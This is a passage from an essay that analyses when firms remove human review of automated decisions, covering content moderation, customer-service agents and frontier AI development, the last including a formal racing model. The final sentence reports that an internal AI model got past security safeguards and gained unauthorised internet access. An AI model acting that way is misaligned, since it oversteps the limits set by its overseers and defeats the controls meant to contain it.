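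Platforms subject to the ban on deciding appeals solely by automated means can still remove posts automatically, but qualified staff must supervise the appeals. Small platforms can let software decide appeals too, or offer no appeal. If small platforms had less human review of appeals than large ones, the law could be the reason, and the comparison would be weak evidence of how firms of different sizes behave when they are free to choose.

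The reporting rules create a bigger problem because they exempt small platforms from submitting their decisions to the database and from publishing the number of moderators they employ. Researchers therefore cannot tell when these platforms automated removal. The exemption depends on staff and finances rather than the number of decisions, so a site with 40 employees could remove millions of posts automatically and never appear in the data.

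### Eight very large platforms compared

The European Commission introduced common templates for platforms' reports in July 2025, and platforms published the first reports using them in February 2026. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares these reports with 630 million statements of reasons that eight platforms sent to the database. Both sources cover the second half of 2025 and should agree. The table shows the restrictions that platforms imposed on their own initiative for breaches of their terms.

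| Platform | Monthly EU users (millions) | Restrictions in own report (millions) | Restrictions in database (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, including ads | 479 | 78.2 | 49.2 |
| Instagram | 289 | 55.9 | 53.1 |
| Facebook | 262 | 171.8 | 183.9 |
| TikTok | 178 | 258.7 | 169.2 |
| Snapchat | 97 | 19.8 | 0.7 |
| Pinterest | 85 | 184.3 | 168.6 |
| X | 65 | 20.9 | None |
| LinkedIn | 55 | 4.0 | 0.2 |

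The number of users is a poor predictor of how many moderation decisions a platform makes. Pinterest has about a third as many EU users as Facebook but reported slightly more restrictions. Even LinkedIn, at the bottom of the table, imposed about 8 million restrictions a year at this rate, many times the break-even volumes in the earlier examples. If those examples are roughly right for moderation, all eight platforms are large enough to automate, so differences between them are weak evidence for or against the size claim.

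The database is also unreliable for ranking platforms by how much they automate. According to *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), platforms seem to differ in how they fill in its separate fields for automated detection and automated decisions. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok labelled 91% of its statements as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram labelled none that way, although their own reports describe extensive automated moderation. Pinterest labelled 99% as partly automated decisions on content that was not detected automatically, yet its report gives a very high share of solely automated decisions.

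X's account is the least believable. It reported to the database that people had made almost all of its decisions without any automation, on the same day that users posted the content. X's own reports acknowledge automated tools, and *Trading nuance for scale* cites earlier research that found the same contradiction.

TikTok's figures are more useful because the automated share is fairly consistent between its two sources. TikTok, which handles a very high volume, appears to have ended pre-decision review for most of its restrictions. Human review may still have been possible. At 30 seconds each, about 2,400 full-time moderators could have checked all 259 million restrictions in TikTok's report. The real number would be higher because moderators would also have to check flagged posts that turned out to be harmless, but YouTube alone reported 6,024 moderators.

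TikTok reports that its automated systems are correct for 97.6% of the posts they identify as violations. If the error rate for its automatic restrictions is the remaining 2.4%, the company wrongly restricted about 3.7 million posts or accounts in six months. Facebook reports a figure of 96%, but its systems found only 52% of violations. The companies made these measurements themselves, and nobody has shown that they used the same method.

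Successful appeals are another possible measure of error. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, independent dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases from major platforms and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. The 52% figure can't be applied to all removals, because few users take a case that far and those who do probably have strong cases. It also doesn't separate automated decisions from human ones.

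### Volunteers, shared filters and small platforms

Wikipedia is also a very large platform under the DSA, but volunteers do most of its moderation. For the foundation that runs the site, c in the break-even rule is therefore close to zero, and removing human review would save almost nothing at any volume. Volunteers still run bots that undo obvious vandalism within seconds, though any editor can reverse a bot's decision. On Reddit, volunteer moderators can set rules under which a program removes posts in their forums. These volunteers aren't trying to cut wages or satisfy shareholders, so a shortage of time can be enough to make them automate decisions.

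Small platforms can automate some removals with shared filters. When a trained reviewer confirms that an image shows child abuse, a program such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA turns the image into a short code called a hash. The hash stays nearly the same if someone resizes or slightly edits the image. Organisations share lists of these hashes, so a small image host can compare each upload with the list and block any match without employing anyone to look at such material.

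One person's decision to add an item to a shared list can apply to millions of later uploads across many firms. Filters block matching uploads automatically, but the human work behind the list makes mistakes less likely. These filters recognise only known material. To judge new posts, a small platform can buy a classifier from a vendor, which lowers its break-even volume just as buying credit scores does for a small bank.

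Buying a classifier suits some small platforms better than others. A new dating app could use one from its first day and never employ a moderator. A hobby forum with 200 posts a day has little reason to buy one, because a single volunteer can read everything. Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, leaves most moderation to whoever runs each server, and that person may know the users well enough to recognise a joke that software would remove. Of these small platforms, only the dating app would have automated early. Without data on how common each type is, we cannot tell whether small platforms as a group automated before or after large ones.

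### YouTube's use of fewer reviewers in 2020

The Covid-19 pandemic provides a natural experiment, because it cut the number of reviewers for reasons unrelated to competition or better software. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that reviewers normally assessed the videos its classifiers flagged, and each quarter cleared millions that did not break the rules. When reviewers had to stay at home, YouTube let software remove more videos by itself rather than remove only what the remaining staff had time to check.

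The table uses figures from YouTube and from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | Roughly half as many | About 11 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | About 41,000 | 161,000 |

YouTube users appealed about 3% of removals in both quarters, but their appeals were twice as likely to succeed in the second. The share of all removals that YouTube later reversed therefore doubled, to about 1.5%. This is strong evidence that reviewers had been preventing mistakes.

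The true error rate was probably higher than 1.5%, because many users never appeal. Users also had less reason to appeal because YouTube issued strikes, the penalties that can eventually close a channel, for videos removed without human review only when it was very confident that they broke the rules.

Some of the increase came from YouTube's decision to accept more mistakes in sensitive areas such as violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. Fewer reviewers and stricter thresholds both raised the number of wrongful removals, and the published totals do not separate the two effects. The first quarter may also be a poor baseline, since the second quarter's 11 million removals were only about a fifth more than the 9 million a year earlier. Google also changed how it counted appeals in June 2020, which makes the comparison between quarters less exact.

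Software was the first to detect 95% of the videos YouTube removed in the second quarter of 2020, up from 87% a year earlier, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). That share changed much less than the amount of human review, so a researcher who had only the detection figures could easily have missed the change in review.

YouTube later brought back human moderators to vet potentially harmful content, its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the *Financial Times*, according to Search Engine Journal. YouTube said it was sending returning reviewers to the areas where they would have the most impact. Having already switched, the company could have left the software in charge and saved on wages. Its decision to bring reviewers back suggests that the software of 2020 made too many wrong removals for full automation to be worthwhile,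 even at one of the highest decision volumes in the world.

Facebook and Instagram, by contrast, cut back human review of appeals. The digital-rights group EFF notes that Instagram recorded no appeals in the second quarter of 2020. In the previous quarter, users had appealed about 8,100 removals of alleged terrorist content alone. A platform can thus reduce its recorded mistakes to zero by no longer letting users report them.

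### Meta and TikTok replace moderators

Software has improved a great deal since 2020. In March 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and depend less on outside suppliers of moderators (Meta, 2026). People would still make the most critical decisions, such as those on appeals against closed accounts and reports to the police. The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026) notes that Meta had long relied on thousands of outside contractors.

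heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that large language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta. The company aimed to have them handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026.

The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* cites a *Financial Times* report that Meta expected to save billions of dollars a year from the rollout. Meta disputes that cost was the motive and gives accuracy as its reason, saying that in tests its models make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. It could well have both motives.

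Models can make fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average but more for some users. Suppose reviewers are wrong in 5% of cases in every language, and models make 13% fewer mistakes overall. If the models are wrong in 3.5% of English cases, and English makes up 60% of the total, they must be wrong in about 5.6% of cases in other languages, compared with the reviewers' 5%. This fits what Meta employees told the *Guardian*. According to Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, they complained that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and that some teams have lost a third to a half of their staff.

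There is little outside evidence. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored logged 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. That is about six times as many a month, but the increase may be because more people learned where to report takedowns. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, have asked the company to publish its test results (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). Results broken down by language would show whether there are problems in particular languages that the average hides.

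Replacing reviewers may also make later models harder to train. The Decoder reports that Meta's models learn from past decisions by human reviewers. If people review only a few unusual cases, the company will have fewer examples of how reviewers judge new slang or new scams.

Outside content moderation, Meta has found limits to replacing staff with AI. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company considered cutting some teams by up to 60%, then cancelled a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents did less than it had hoped.

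TikTok has cut moderators too, but its job losses are harder to interpret. In August 2025 it announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London, according to Elton. When it cut more trust and safety jobs around the world in July 2026, it told The Straits Times that it was reorganising and centralising its teams, and did not attribute the layoffs to AI. *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (The Irish Times, 2026) puts the planned net loss there at about 300 jobs, after counting 320 new posts. The company is also closing its Nashville office, which employs 250 people, including moderators (Hutchinson, *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*, 2026).

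*TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) describes how the two platforms are cutting moderators in Ireland and Spain as they turn to AI and transfer part of the work elsewhere. These cuts reduce human review when software replaces a moderator, but not when the job moves to someone in a cheaper city.

### Evidence of competitive pressure

The clearest sign of competitive pressure comes from Meta's internal risk reviews, in which staff check new features for dangers to privacy, children and public debate. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (May 2025) reported, from internal documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of these reviews. Previously, risk assessors had to approve a feature before a product team could launch it. Under the new process, the team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision. The team must confirm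 that it has met any requirements, but a person outside the team reviews the project only in some cases, such as when it involves new risks or the team requests a review.

| Decision | Stated reason | Other reported motives | Evidence of competitive pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta automates risk reviews, 2025 | Simpler decisions | Faster launches, politics | NPR names growing competition as a factor |
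| Meta replaces moderators, 2026 | Accuracy | Savings of billions a year | No direct evidence |
| TikTok cuts moderators, 2025–26 | Reorganisation | AI, moving work elsewhere | No direct evidence |

NPR describes a years-long effort by Meta to use AI to move faster amid growing competition from TikTok, OpenAI, Snap and others. It also links the change to Meta's looser speech policies and its chief executive's attempts to win favour with President Trump. Competition is one of several plausible causes, and NPR does not show that Meta would have kept the reviewers without competition.

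Competition is more likely to matter in product approval than in ordinary moderation, because slow approval delays a product, whereas slow moderation usually leaves a post online. Meta makes far fewer approval decisions than moderation decisions, so automating them saves less in wages, and a mistake can affect billions of users. By the break-even rule, these human reviews should be among the last a firm removes, unless delay is very costly. Meta says it automates only low-risk decisions and audits them, but the documents show it was also considering automation for youth risk and AI safety.

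The law seems to have slowed the change in Europe. According to an internal announcement, decisions about products and data in the EU would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland. Meta faces many of the same rivals there as in the US, so regulation is a more likely cause of the difference than competition. To test whether competition affects large platforms more than small ones, researchers would need similar documents from a smaller rival such as Snap, showing whether and when it also shortened its reviews.

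## Customer service: replacing staff and bringing them back

Customer service shows what firms do when the loss of human help is visible and easy to undo. Customers notice when they can't reach a person, and a company can bring support staff back within weeks. Some large companies have cut human support and then restored part of it, though not always because the software made mistakes. There is much less evidence on small firms, partly because the press seldom covers them.

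### How an AI agent handles a request

An AI agent is software that can take actions as well as write replies. When a customer types a question, the agent usually searches the company's help articles, gives the most relevant passages to a language model and sends the customer the model's answer. If the request requires an action, such as changing a delivery address, the agent uses another program to do it. It hands the case to a person if the customer asks for one, the agent finds no answer, or a company rule requires it.

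Salesforce, a US business-software company, sells an agent called Agentforce and uses it on its own help site. VentureBeat's *Salesforce used AI to cut support load by 5%* describes some early problems. The site had 740,000 pieces of content, including many articles about resetting passwords, and the agent struggled to choose between them until staff deleted old articles and merged duplicates. Salesforce had also told the agent not to discuss competitors, including Microsoft, so it refused to help customers connect Microsoft Teams to Salesforce's software.

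A company can also replace the model with a fixed rule for some steps. In *Salesforce disputes reports it cut 4,000 roles over AI* (Bacudo, 2026), critics describe a home security company whose agent sometimes failed to send a satisfaction survey after a conversation. A fixed rule now sends it every time. Salesforce calls this standard practice for steps where mistakes would be serious. The step is still automatic, but it is now predictable.

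Companies divide the work between software and staff in different ways.

| Company | What the software does | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Vivino (wine marketplace) | Looks up orders and answers account questions | Handle other requests |
| PenFed (US credit union) | Transcribes calls and prepares updates to customers' records | Approve each update |
| L'Oréal (cosmetics) | Issues discount codes | Tell the software when to issue one |
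| Commonwealth Bank (Australia) | Sorts incoming calls | Answer calls that need a person |

PenFed uses pre-decision review and still expects to save nearly $1.6 million this year, according to *Salesforce’s AI Agents Are Now Outworking Its Human Support Teams* (Fisher, 2026). At L'Oréal, an adviser used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a discount code, and now types a prompt. *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that handling time fell by 64%. If software cut the cost of a review in the earlier break-even example by 64%, from $4 to $1.44, each review would cost less than the $1.80 of losses it prevents, and no firm would gain by removing review, whatever its volume.

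A firm can also use the break-even rule to help decide which refunds an agent should make alone. With the earlier figures, the agent could make refunds of up to about $333 without review. But customers may learn the limit and make false claims just below it. If that raised the error rate from 2% to 6%, the limit should fall to about $111. Changes to an account need more caution than small refunds, because a thief who gets the agent to change an email address could take over the account.

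### Who answers and who checks

When an employee answers a customer without using software, usually nobody checks the reply before the customer gets it. Because no decision is automated, there is no human review in the sense used here. Replacing that employee with an AI agent turns a human decision directly into an automatic one. Job cuts in customer service therefore measure the loss of employees who answer customers, which may differ from the loss of employees who review automated decisions.

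Checking can grow while the number of people answering customers falls. Salesforce (2026) reported in January that its support team had shrunk through attrition and redeployment. But the manager responsible for evaluating the AI agent's answers, a form of after-the-fact audit, needed to double his team and recruited from the support staff.

Salesforce checked much more closely at first. It offered the agent to about 10% of the site's traffic, and in the first week staff read all 126 conversations. By mid-2025 there were 45,000 a week. At two minutes each, reading them all would take 1,500 hours a week, or about 40 full-time employees. That would be expensive but possible, since Salesforce still had thousands of support staff, although VentureBeat describes it as impossible at scale. A small firm with 126 conversations a week could keep reading them all, which would take about four hours a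 week.

### When customers could not reach a person

Bernard Slowey, who led the Salesforce project, told VentureBeat that his team celebrated when the agent passed only 1% of conversations to a person. Then they read the conversations and found frustrated customers asking for a person while the agent kept trying to answer. Salesforce made it easier to reach someone, and the share passed to a person rose to about 5%.

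The company says that customer satisfaction rose too, and that the AI agent and staff together did better than either alone. In the meta-analysis, by contrast, people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The results are not directly comparable, because in customer service the person takes over the case instead of deciding it jointly with the software.

The evidence has some weaknesses. Salesforce sells the agent and gave VentureBeat no satisfaction scores. It also taught the agent to apologise to customers with urgent problems, which may explain part of the improvement. A better test would randomly give some customers an easy way to reach a person, then compare how many in each group got a correct answer and how many were still customers a year later.

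Even so, Salesforce accepted a higher cost to keep the new arrangement. Raising handovers from 1% to 5% of 45,000 weekly conversations sends another 1,800 a week to staff. At an assumed $8 each, that would cost about $750,000 a year. The expense is worthwhile if keeping a frustrated customer from reaching a person costs Salesforce more than $8 on average.

A handover rate can also be low because customers give up before reaching a person. In mid-2025 the agent resolved 84% of questions and handed over about 5%. If both are shares of the same total, about 11% of conversations, or nearly 5,000 a week, ended without being resolved or handed over.

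### Salesforce's smaller support team

In late August 2025, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that he had cut support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because he needed "less heads". *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that the company's AI agent and its human staff were then handling about the same number of conversations, with nearly identical satisfaction scores.

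Some news reports described 4,000 job cuts. In February 2026 Salesforce told Bacudo that it had not laid off 4,000 employees, but had moved some to other work, left vacancies unfilled and let numbers fall as people left. Both accounts can be true, because a support team can shrink by 4,000 without that many dismissals. Salesforce also denied changing its plans because the agent was unreliable, so this is not a clear case of a reversal.

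The table shows what the company has reported about its own help service.

| Date | Conversations or enquiries the agent had handled | Share it resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 1 million | 84% |
| September 2025 | 1.5 million | Not given |
| January 2026 | 2.6 million | 63% |
| May 2026 | 4 million | Not given |
| Mid-2026 | 4.3 million | 70% |

The final row comes from CXM's *Salesforce Unveils Help Agent With Outcome-Based Pricing*. The share resolved may have fallen because Salesforce changed what it counts as resolved or gave the agent harder questions, so these figures do not show that the agent got worse. For the same reason, a single resolution rate is a poor basis for deciding how many staff to keep.

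The savings were also smaller than the fall in staff suggests. Support headcount fell by 44%, but *Salesforce ‘Needs Less Heads,’ So It Cut 4,000 Jobs* (Shein, 2025) reports that support costs had fallen by 17% since the start of 2025. Timing may explain some of the gap, and running the agent also costs money. VentureBeat reported only a 5% fall in support cases in mid-2025, when the agent was resolving 84% of questions, so many of its conversations had probably replaced a search of the help site rather than a request to an engineer.

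According to Fisher, the agent had handled twice as many enquiries as human staff by May 2026. Salesforce cut another 133 jobs in August, in its third round of the year. *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round* (Stan, 2026) notes that many were engineering jobs and that the official filings did not mention AI. These cuts are therefore weak evidence about customer service.

### The reversals at Commonwealth Bank and Klarna

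In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. According to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Staff told their union that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's Fair Work Commission.

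The bank kept the jobs after a three-week review, according to *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025). Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error* quotes the bank's admission that it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports more specifically that managers had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months.

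The bank's own figure only weakly supported the cuts. If a call takes ten minutes, including notes, 2,000 calls are about nine people's work for a week. Making 45 people redundant would be justified only if each call took about 50 minutes or the bank expected the bot to remove many more calls later.

The bank reversed the cuts but kept the technology. iTnews reports in *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* that the bank is extending an AI agent that connects customers to support. The union counted more than 1,000 job cuts at the bank in 2026 by September, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026). The latest round mainly affected technology staff, and the bank says more than 500 people whose jobs it cut in 2026 have moved to other roles there.

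Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is a more famous case, but the details are less certain. Salesforce says Klarna replaced 700 customer service employees with AI and began hiring people again less than a year later. Information Age reports that Klarna rehired some of its staff, and Mitchell mentions reports that employees from marketing, engineering and legal had to answer phones. According to *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* (Chum, 2026), the company found that it needed experts for complicated cases.

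Klarna may have dismissed fewer than 700 people, even if its software does the work of that many. Without the company's staffing records, it is also impossible to tell how much of the human service it restored. Klarna has continued to develop AI agents. In November 2026 it announced one that can find and buy products for customers (Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026), although this is a shopping service and not its support bot.

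### What a reversal reveals

A firm may bring staff back because it underestimated the value of human help, but there are other reasons. Commonwealth Bank misjudged how many calls would remain for its staff, which is only weak evidence of how often people would have caught the bot's mistakes. The union's campaign also gave the bank another reason to reverse the cuts, so it might have done so even if it still thought it could manage with fewer people. Salesforce's change to handovers is better evidence that a firm had underestimated the value of human help, because staff read the conversations and saw why customers were unhappy.

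Some reversals are to be expected even if firms judge the odds correctly. Suppose a firm has a 60% chance of gaining $1 million by replacing its support staff and a 40% chance of losing $800,000, including the cost of hiring people back. It would gain $280,000 on average, so it should try. If many firms did the same, about four in ten would have to hire staff back.

Large firms may find it cheaper than small firms to bring back support staff they have replaced. They can try an AI agent on a tenth of their customers and, if it does poorly, move former support staff back from other departments. A small firm that dismisses its only support employee may lose the one person who knows its customers. This difference gives large firms a reason to remove people earlier, in addition to their higher volume of decisions.

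Firms are also more likely to bring staff back when they can see the damage from removing them. Managers soon learn about long queues and angry callers, but a customer who believes a wrong answer about a fee may leave satisfied. Such mistakes could continue for years, so a firm that has not brought staff back was not necessarily right to remove them.

### Smaller firms and payment by result

Small firms can now buy much the same tools as large ones. In June 2026, Salesforce agreed to buy Fin, which makes a customer service agent, for about $3.6 billion, and plans to offer the agent to companies of every size (Salesforce, 2026). Since July, Salesforce has also offered a new pricing plan for its own agent. CXM reports that a business on this plan pays nothing if the customer asks for a person or leaves unsatisfied.

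Suppose a firm pays $8 for each request an employee handles and $2 for each request an AI agent resolves, and the agent resolves 70% of requests. The firm saves an average of $4.20 per request. If setting up the agent costs $10,000 a year, the savings cover this at about 2,400 requests a year, or fewer than seven a day. Many small businesses receive at least that number, so the fixed cost of replacing people no longer gives large firms much of an advantage.

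Payment by result, however, may make it harder for customers to reach a person, because the vendor earns nothing when they do. Salesforce had to correct this mistake on its own site. A conversation may also count as resolved when the customer has accepted a wrong answer. A small firm could protect itself by reading a sample of the conversations billed as resolved.

Fisher describes two organisations with modest resources that use Salesforce's agent. Vivino has 37 support staff for 74 million users, so it resembles the trading firms that had few employees but handled enormous volumes. Florida Prepaid, which manages more than 200,000 college savings accounts, lets the agent handle 75% of calls during business hours and all calls at other times. At night there may be nobody to hand a case to, but the agent has not necessarily replaced anyone, because callers may otherwise have heard a recorded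 message.

Salesforce presented these cases to investors as successes, so they cannot show how often such arrangements fail. They also lack the dates needed to test whether small organisations automated before or after large ones.

### Competition, costs and publicity

The companies mostly gave costs and workload as their reasons. Benioff said he needed fewer people, and Commonwealth Bank said its bot had reduced calls. Neither cited a cheaper or faster rival. Mitchell also reports that, according to observers, ServiceNow, a competitor of Salesforce, kept its headcount steady while AI agents handled 75% of queries. If so, two competitors with similar technology made different choices about staff, and competition did not force either to copy the other.

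Salesforce has a competitive reason to publicise its cuts, because it sells the software that made them possible. UC Today's *Examining the Timing of Salesforce’s AI-Fueled Job Cuts Announcement* notes that Benioff's claim got wide coverage just before the company issued a disappointing forecast, after which its shares fell 4%. A vendor may exaggerate how many people it has replaced, or replace them earlier to impress buyers. This pressure applies mainly to companies that sell AI, whatever their size, and is different from the risk of losing customers who want faster service.

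Press reports also cover large companies more than small ones. *Companies That Have Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026* (O'Sullivan, 2024), updated in July 2026, lists Google, Microsoft, Salesforce and Uber. It also lists monday.com, a software company that said it did not intend its layoffs to replace employees directly with AI. A shop that stops employing its one support worker is unlikely to appear on such a list, and small employers generally don't have to file the public notices that reveal large layoffs.

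Uneven press coverage could make large firms look more likely to replace support staff with AI even if they aren't. Suppose there are 1,000 large firms and 100,000 small ones, and 10% of each group replace support staff with AI. If the press covers half of the 100 large cases and one in a thousand of the 10,000 small ones, readers would see 50 large firms and 10 small ones. Even if small firms were twice as likely as large ones to replace staff, large firms would still make up 50 of the 70 reported cases.

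Vendors' records could avoid much of this bias. Salesforce told Bacudo that it had more than 9,500 paid Agentforce deals by early 2026. If Salesforce recorded when each customer first let the agent answer without approval, how often the agent handed cases to a person, and whether the customer later required approval again, researchers could compare firms by size. They would still need data on firms that chose not to buy an agent.

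## What the evidence implies for oversight of frontier AI

Many of the AI agents that answer customers or sort applications run on models from a few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and they too must decide what a person should check. Only some of the evidence from ordinary firms applies to them, because they are few and all large, much of the harm from their mistakes can fall on outsiders, and one release can affect millions of decisions at other firms.

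People can check frontier AI at three points, and competition affects each differently. A developer's staff can test a model before release and review the code and research that AI produces inside the company. Firms that use the model can review its decisions.

### Few developers and few releases

Researchers cannot test the size claim or the combined claim on frontier developers alone, because the group contains no small firms. The competition claim applies better to these developers. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. As in share trading, a few closely matched rivals can put each other under heavy pressure.

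However, a frontier developer that removes a check mainly saves time, whereas a bank saves wages on every loan it stops reviewing. The developer releases few major models, so checking them adds little to its wage bill. In this respect, testing before release resembles Meta's product approvals more than its moderation of posts.

Suppose a two-week check costs a developer $210 million, with $10 million going to staff and computing and $200 million lost in business to rivals. The model has a 2% chance of a disastrous flaw, and the check would find 60% of such flaws, so it prevents a disaster in 1.2% of releases. The developer gains from the check only if a disaster would cost it more than $17.5 billion. If a disaster did $100 billion of harm but the developer bore only $10 billion of it, the check would prevent $1.2 billion of harm on average but save the developer $120 million, less than the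 check costs, so the developer would skip it. Without rivals, the developer would run the check because it would cost only $10 million.

These numbers are invented, but they show why competition could matter more for a frontier release than for a car loan. Most of the cost of the check comes from competition with rivals, and outsiders receive most of the benefit.

### The racing model

In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled how a race affects the care developers take. *AI & Society* published the paper in 2016.

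In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that capability matters more than skimping on safety.

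How much care the teams take depends on what they know.

If no team knows any capability, even its own, all choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But it also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ ÷ (en),

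or at complete safety if this is more than 1.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses

s = x ÷ (en − e + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take the biggest risks.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety below s − Δ. It would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ, whereas losing gives it an average payoff of s(1 − e). Overtaking isn't worthwhile if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e.

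The table shows the chance of disaster when e is 1 and μ is 1.5.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 3 | 50% | 63% | 63% |
| 5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

A disaster is more likely when there are more teams, and also when the teams have more information. Two teams that know nothing both choose a safety level of 0.75. When both teams know everything, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, and the average lead is 0.5.

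If enmity between the teams (e) falls to 0.5, the risk with five teams falls from 70% to 40% when they have no information, and from 75% to 54% when they have full information.

Extra teams can occasionally reduce the risk. If e is 0.5, μ is 4 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to three cuts the risk from 4.7% to 3.1%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of three teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

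Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss firm size, but capability is a reasonable stand-in for it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets capability as how fast a firm could develop the technology with its talent, money and other resources if it took no precautions. Suppose each team knows only its own capability, e is 1, and the number of teams rises from two to five.

| Team's capability | Safety with two teams | Safety with five teams | Fall |
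|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The stronger team takes more care in both cases, so the size claim is false here, while the competition claim is true. Whether the combined claim is true depends on whether the loss of safety is measured in points or percentages. Competition reduces the stronger team's safety by three times as many points as the weaker team's, but both teams lose 60%.

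### Whether a shared disaster deters racing

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* points out that the model gives every team a payoff of zero after a disaster, so the harm reaches all of them equally. This assumption may fit a global catastrophe, but not a harmful release that ruins one developer while its rivals gain customers. A developer has more reason to be careful in the second case, as long as it can pay for the harm.

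*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the prospect of a larger catastrophe would not make developers slow down, because in its model they race however large the shared loss is. Suppose the first system to be deployed has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every developer loses the same amount, D. If a rival will deploy anyway, a developer that holds back still faces an average loss of 0.1 × D. The size of D therefore doesn't affect its choice, which depends only on the prize for being first.

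The argument fails if holding back makes the rival more careful or gives both developers time to reduce the 10%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a competitor's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race too. The case for racing therefore depends mainly on whether one developer's restraint changes what the others do.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) believes that competition can spread responsible practices through a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a practice and rivals copy it to attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies soon take more interest in it. In the break-even rule, losing recruits this way is like losing customers for lack of human review. The mechanism is plausible for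 practices that recruits can see, but the evidence is a chief executive's recollection of his own company's strategy. Amodei also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real".

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories know the industry from the inside, but the statement doesn't identify any check that a company dropped because of a rival.

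### Developers' checks and Anthropic's delay

Frontier developers' safety frameworks set out which tests a company will run and which safeguards it will need as its models become more capable. A framework can let the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them. The argument for this provision is that a careful company would otherwise lose business while barely reducing the total risk. But if every framework includes it, all developers can relax their safeguards to match the least careful firm, and a developer that misjudges a rival's safeguards could weaken its own unnecessarily.

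The best recent evidence of restraint is Anthropic's announcement on 30 November 2026 that it had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that improve capabilities to alignment projects, which aim to make AI systems behave as people intend (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, but only after an internal model got past security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

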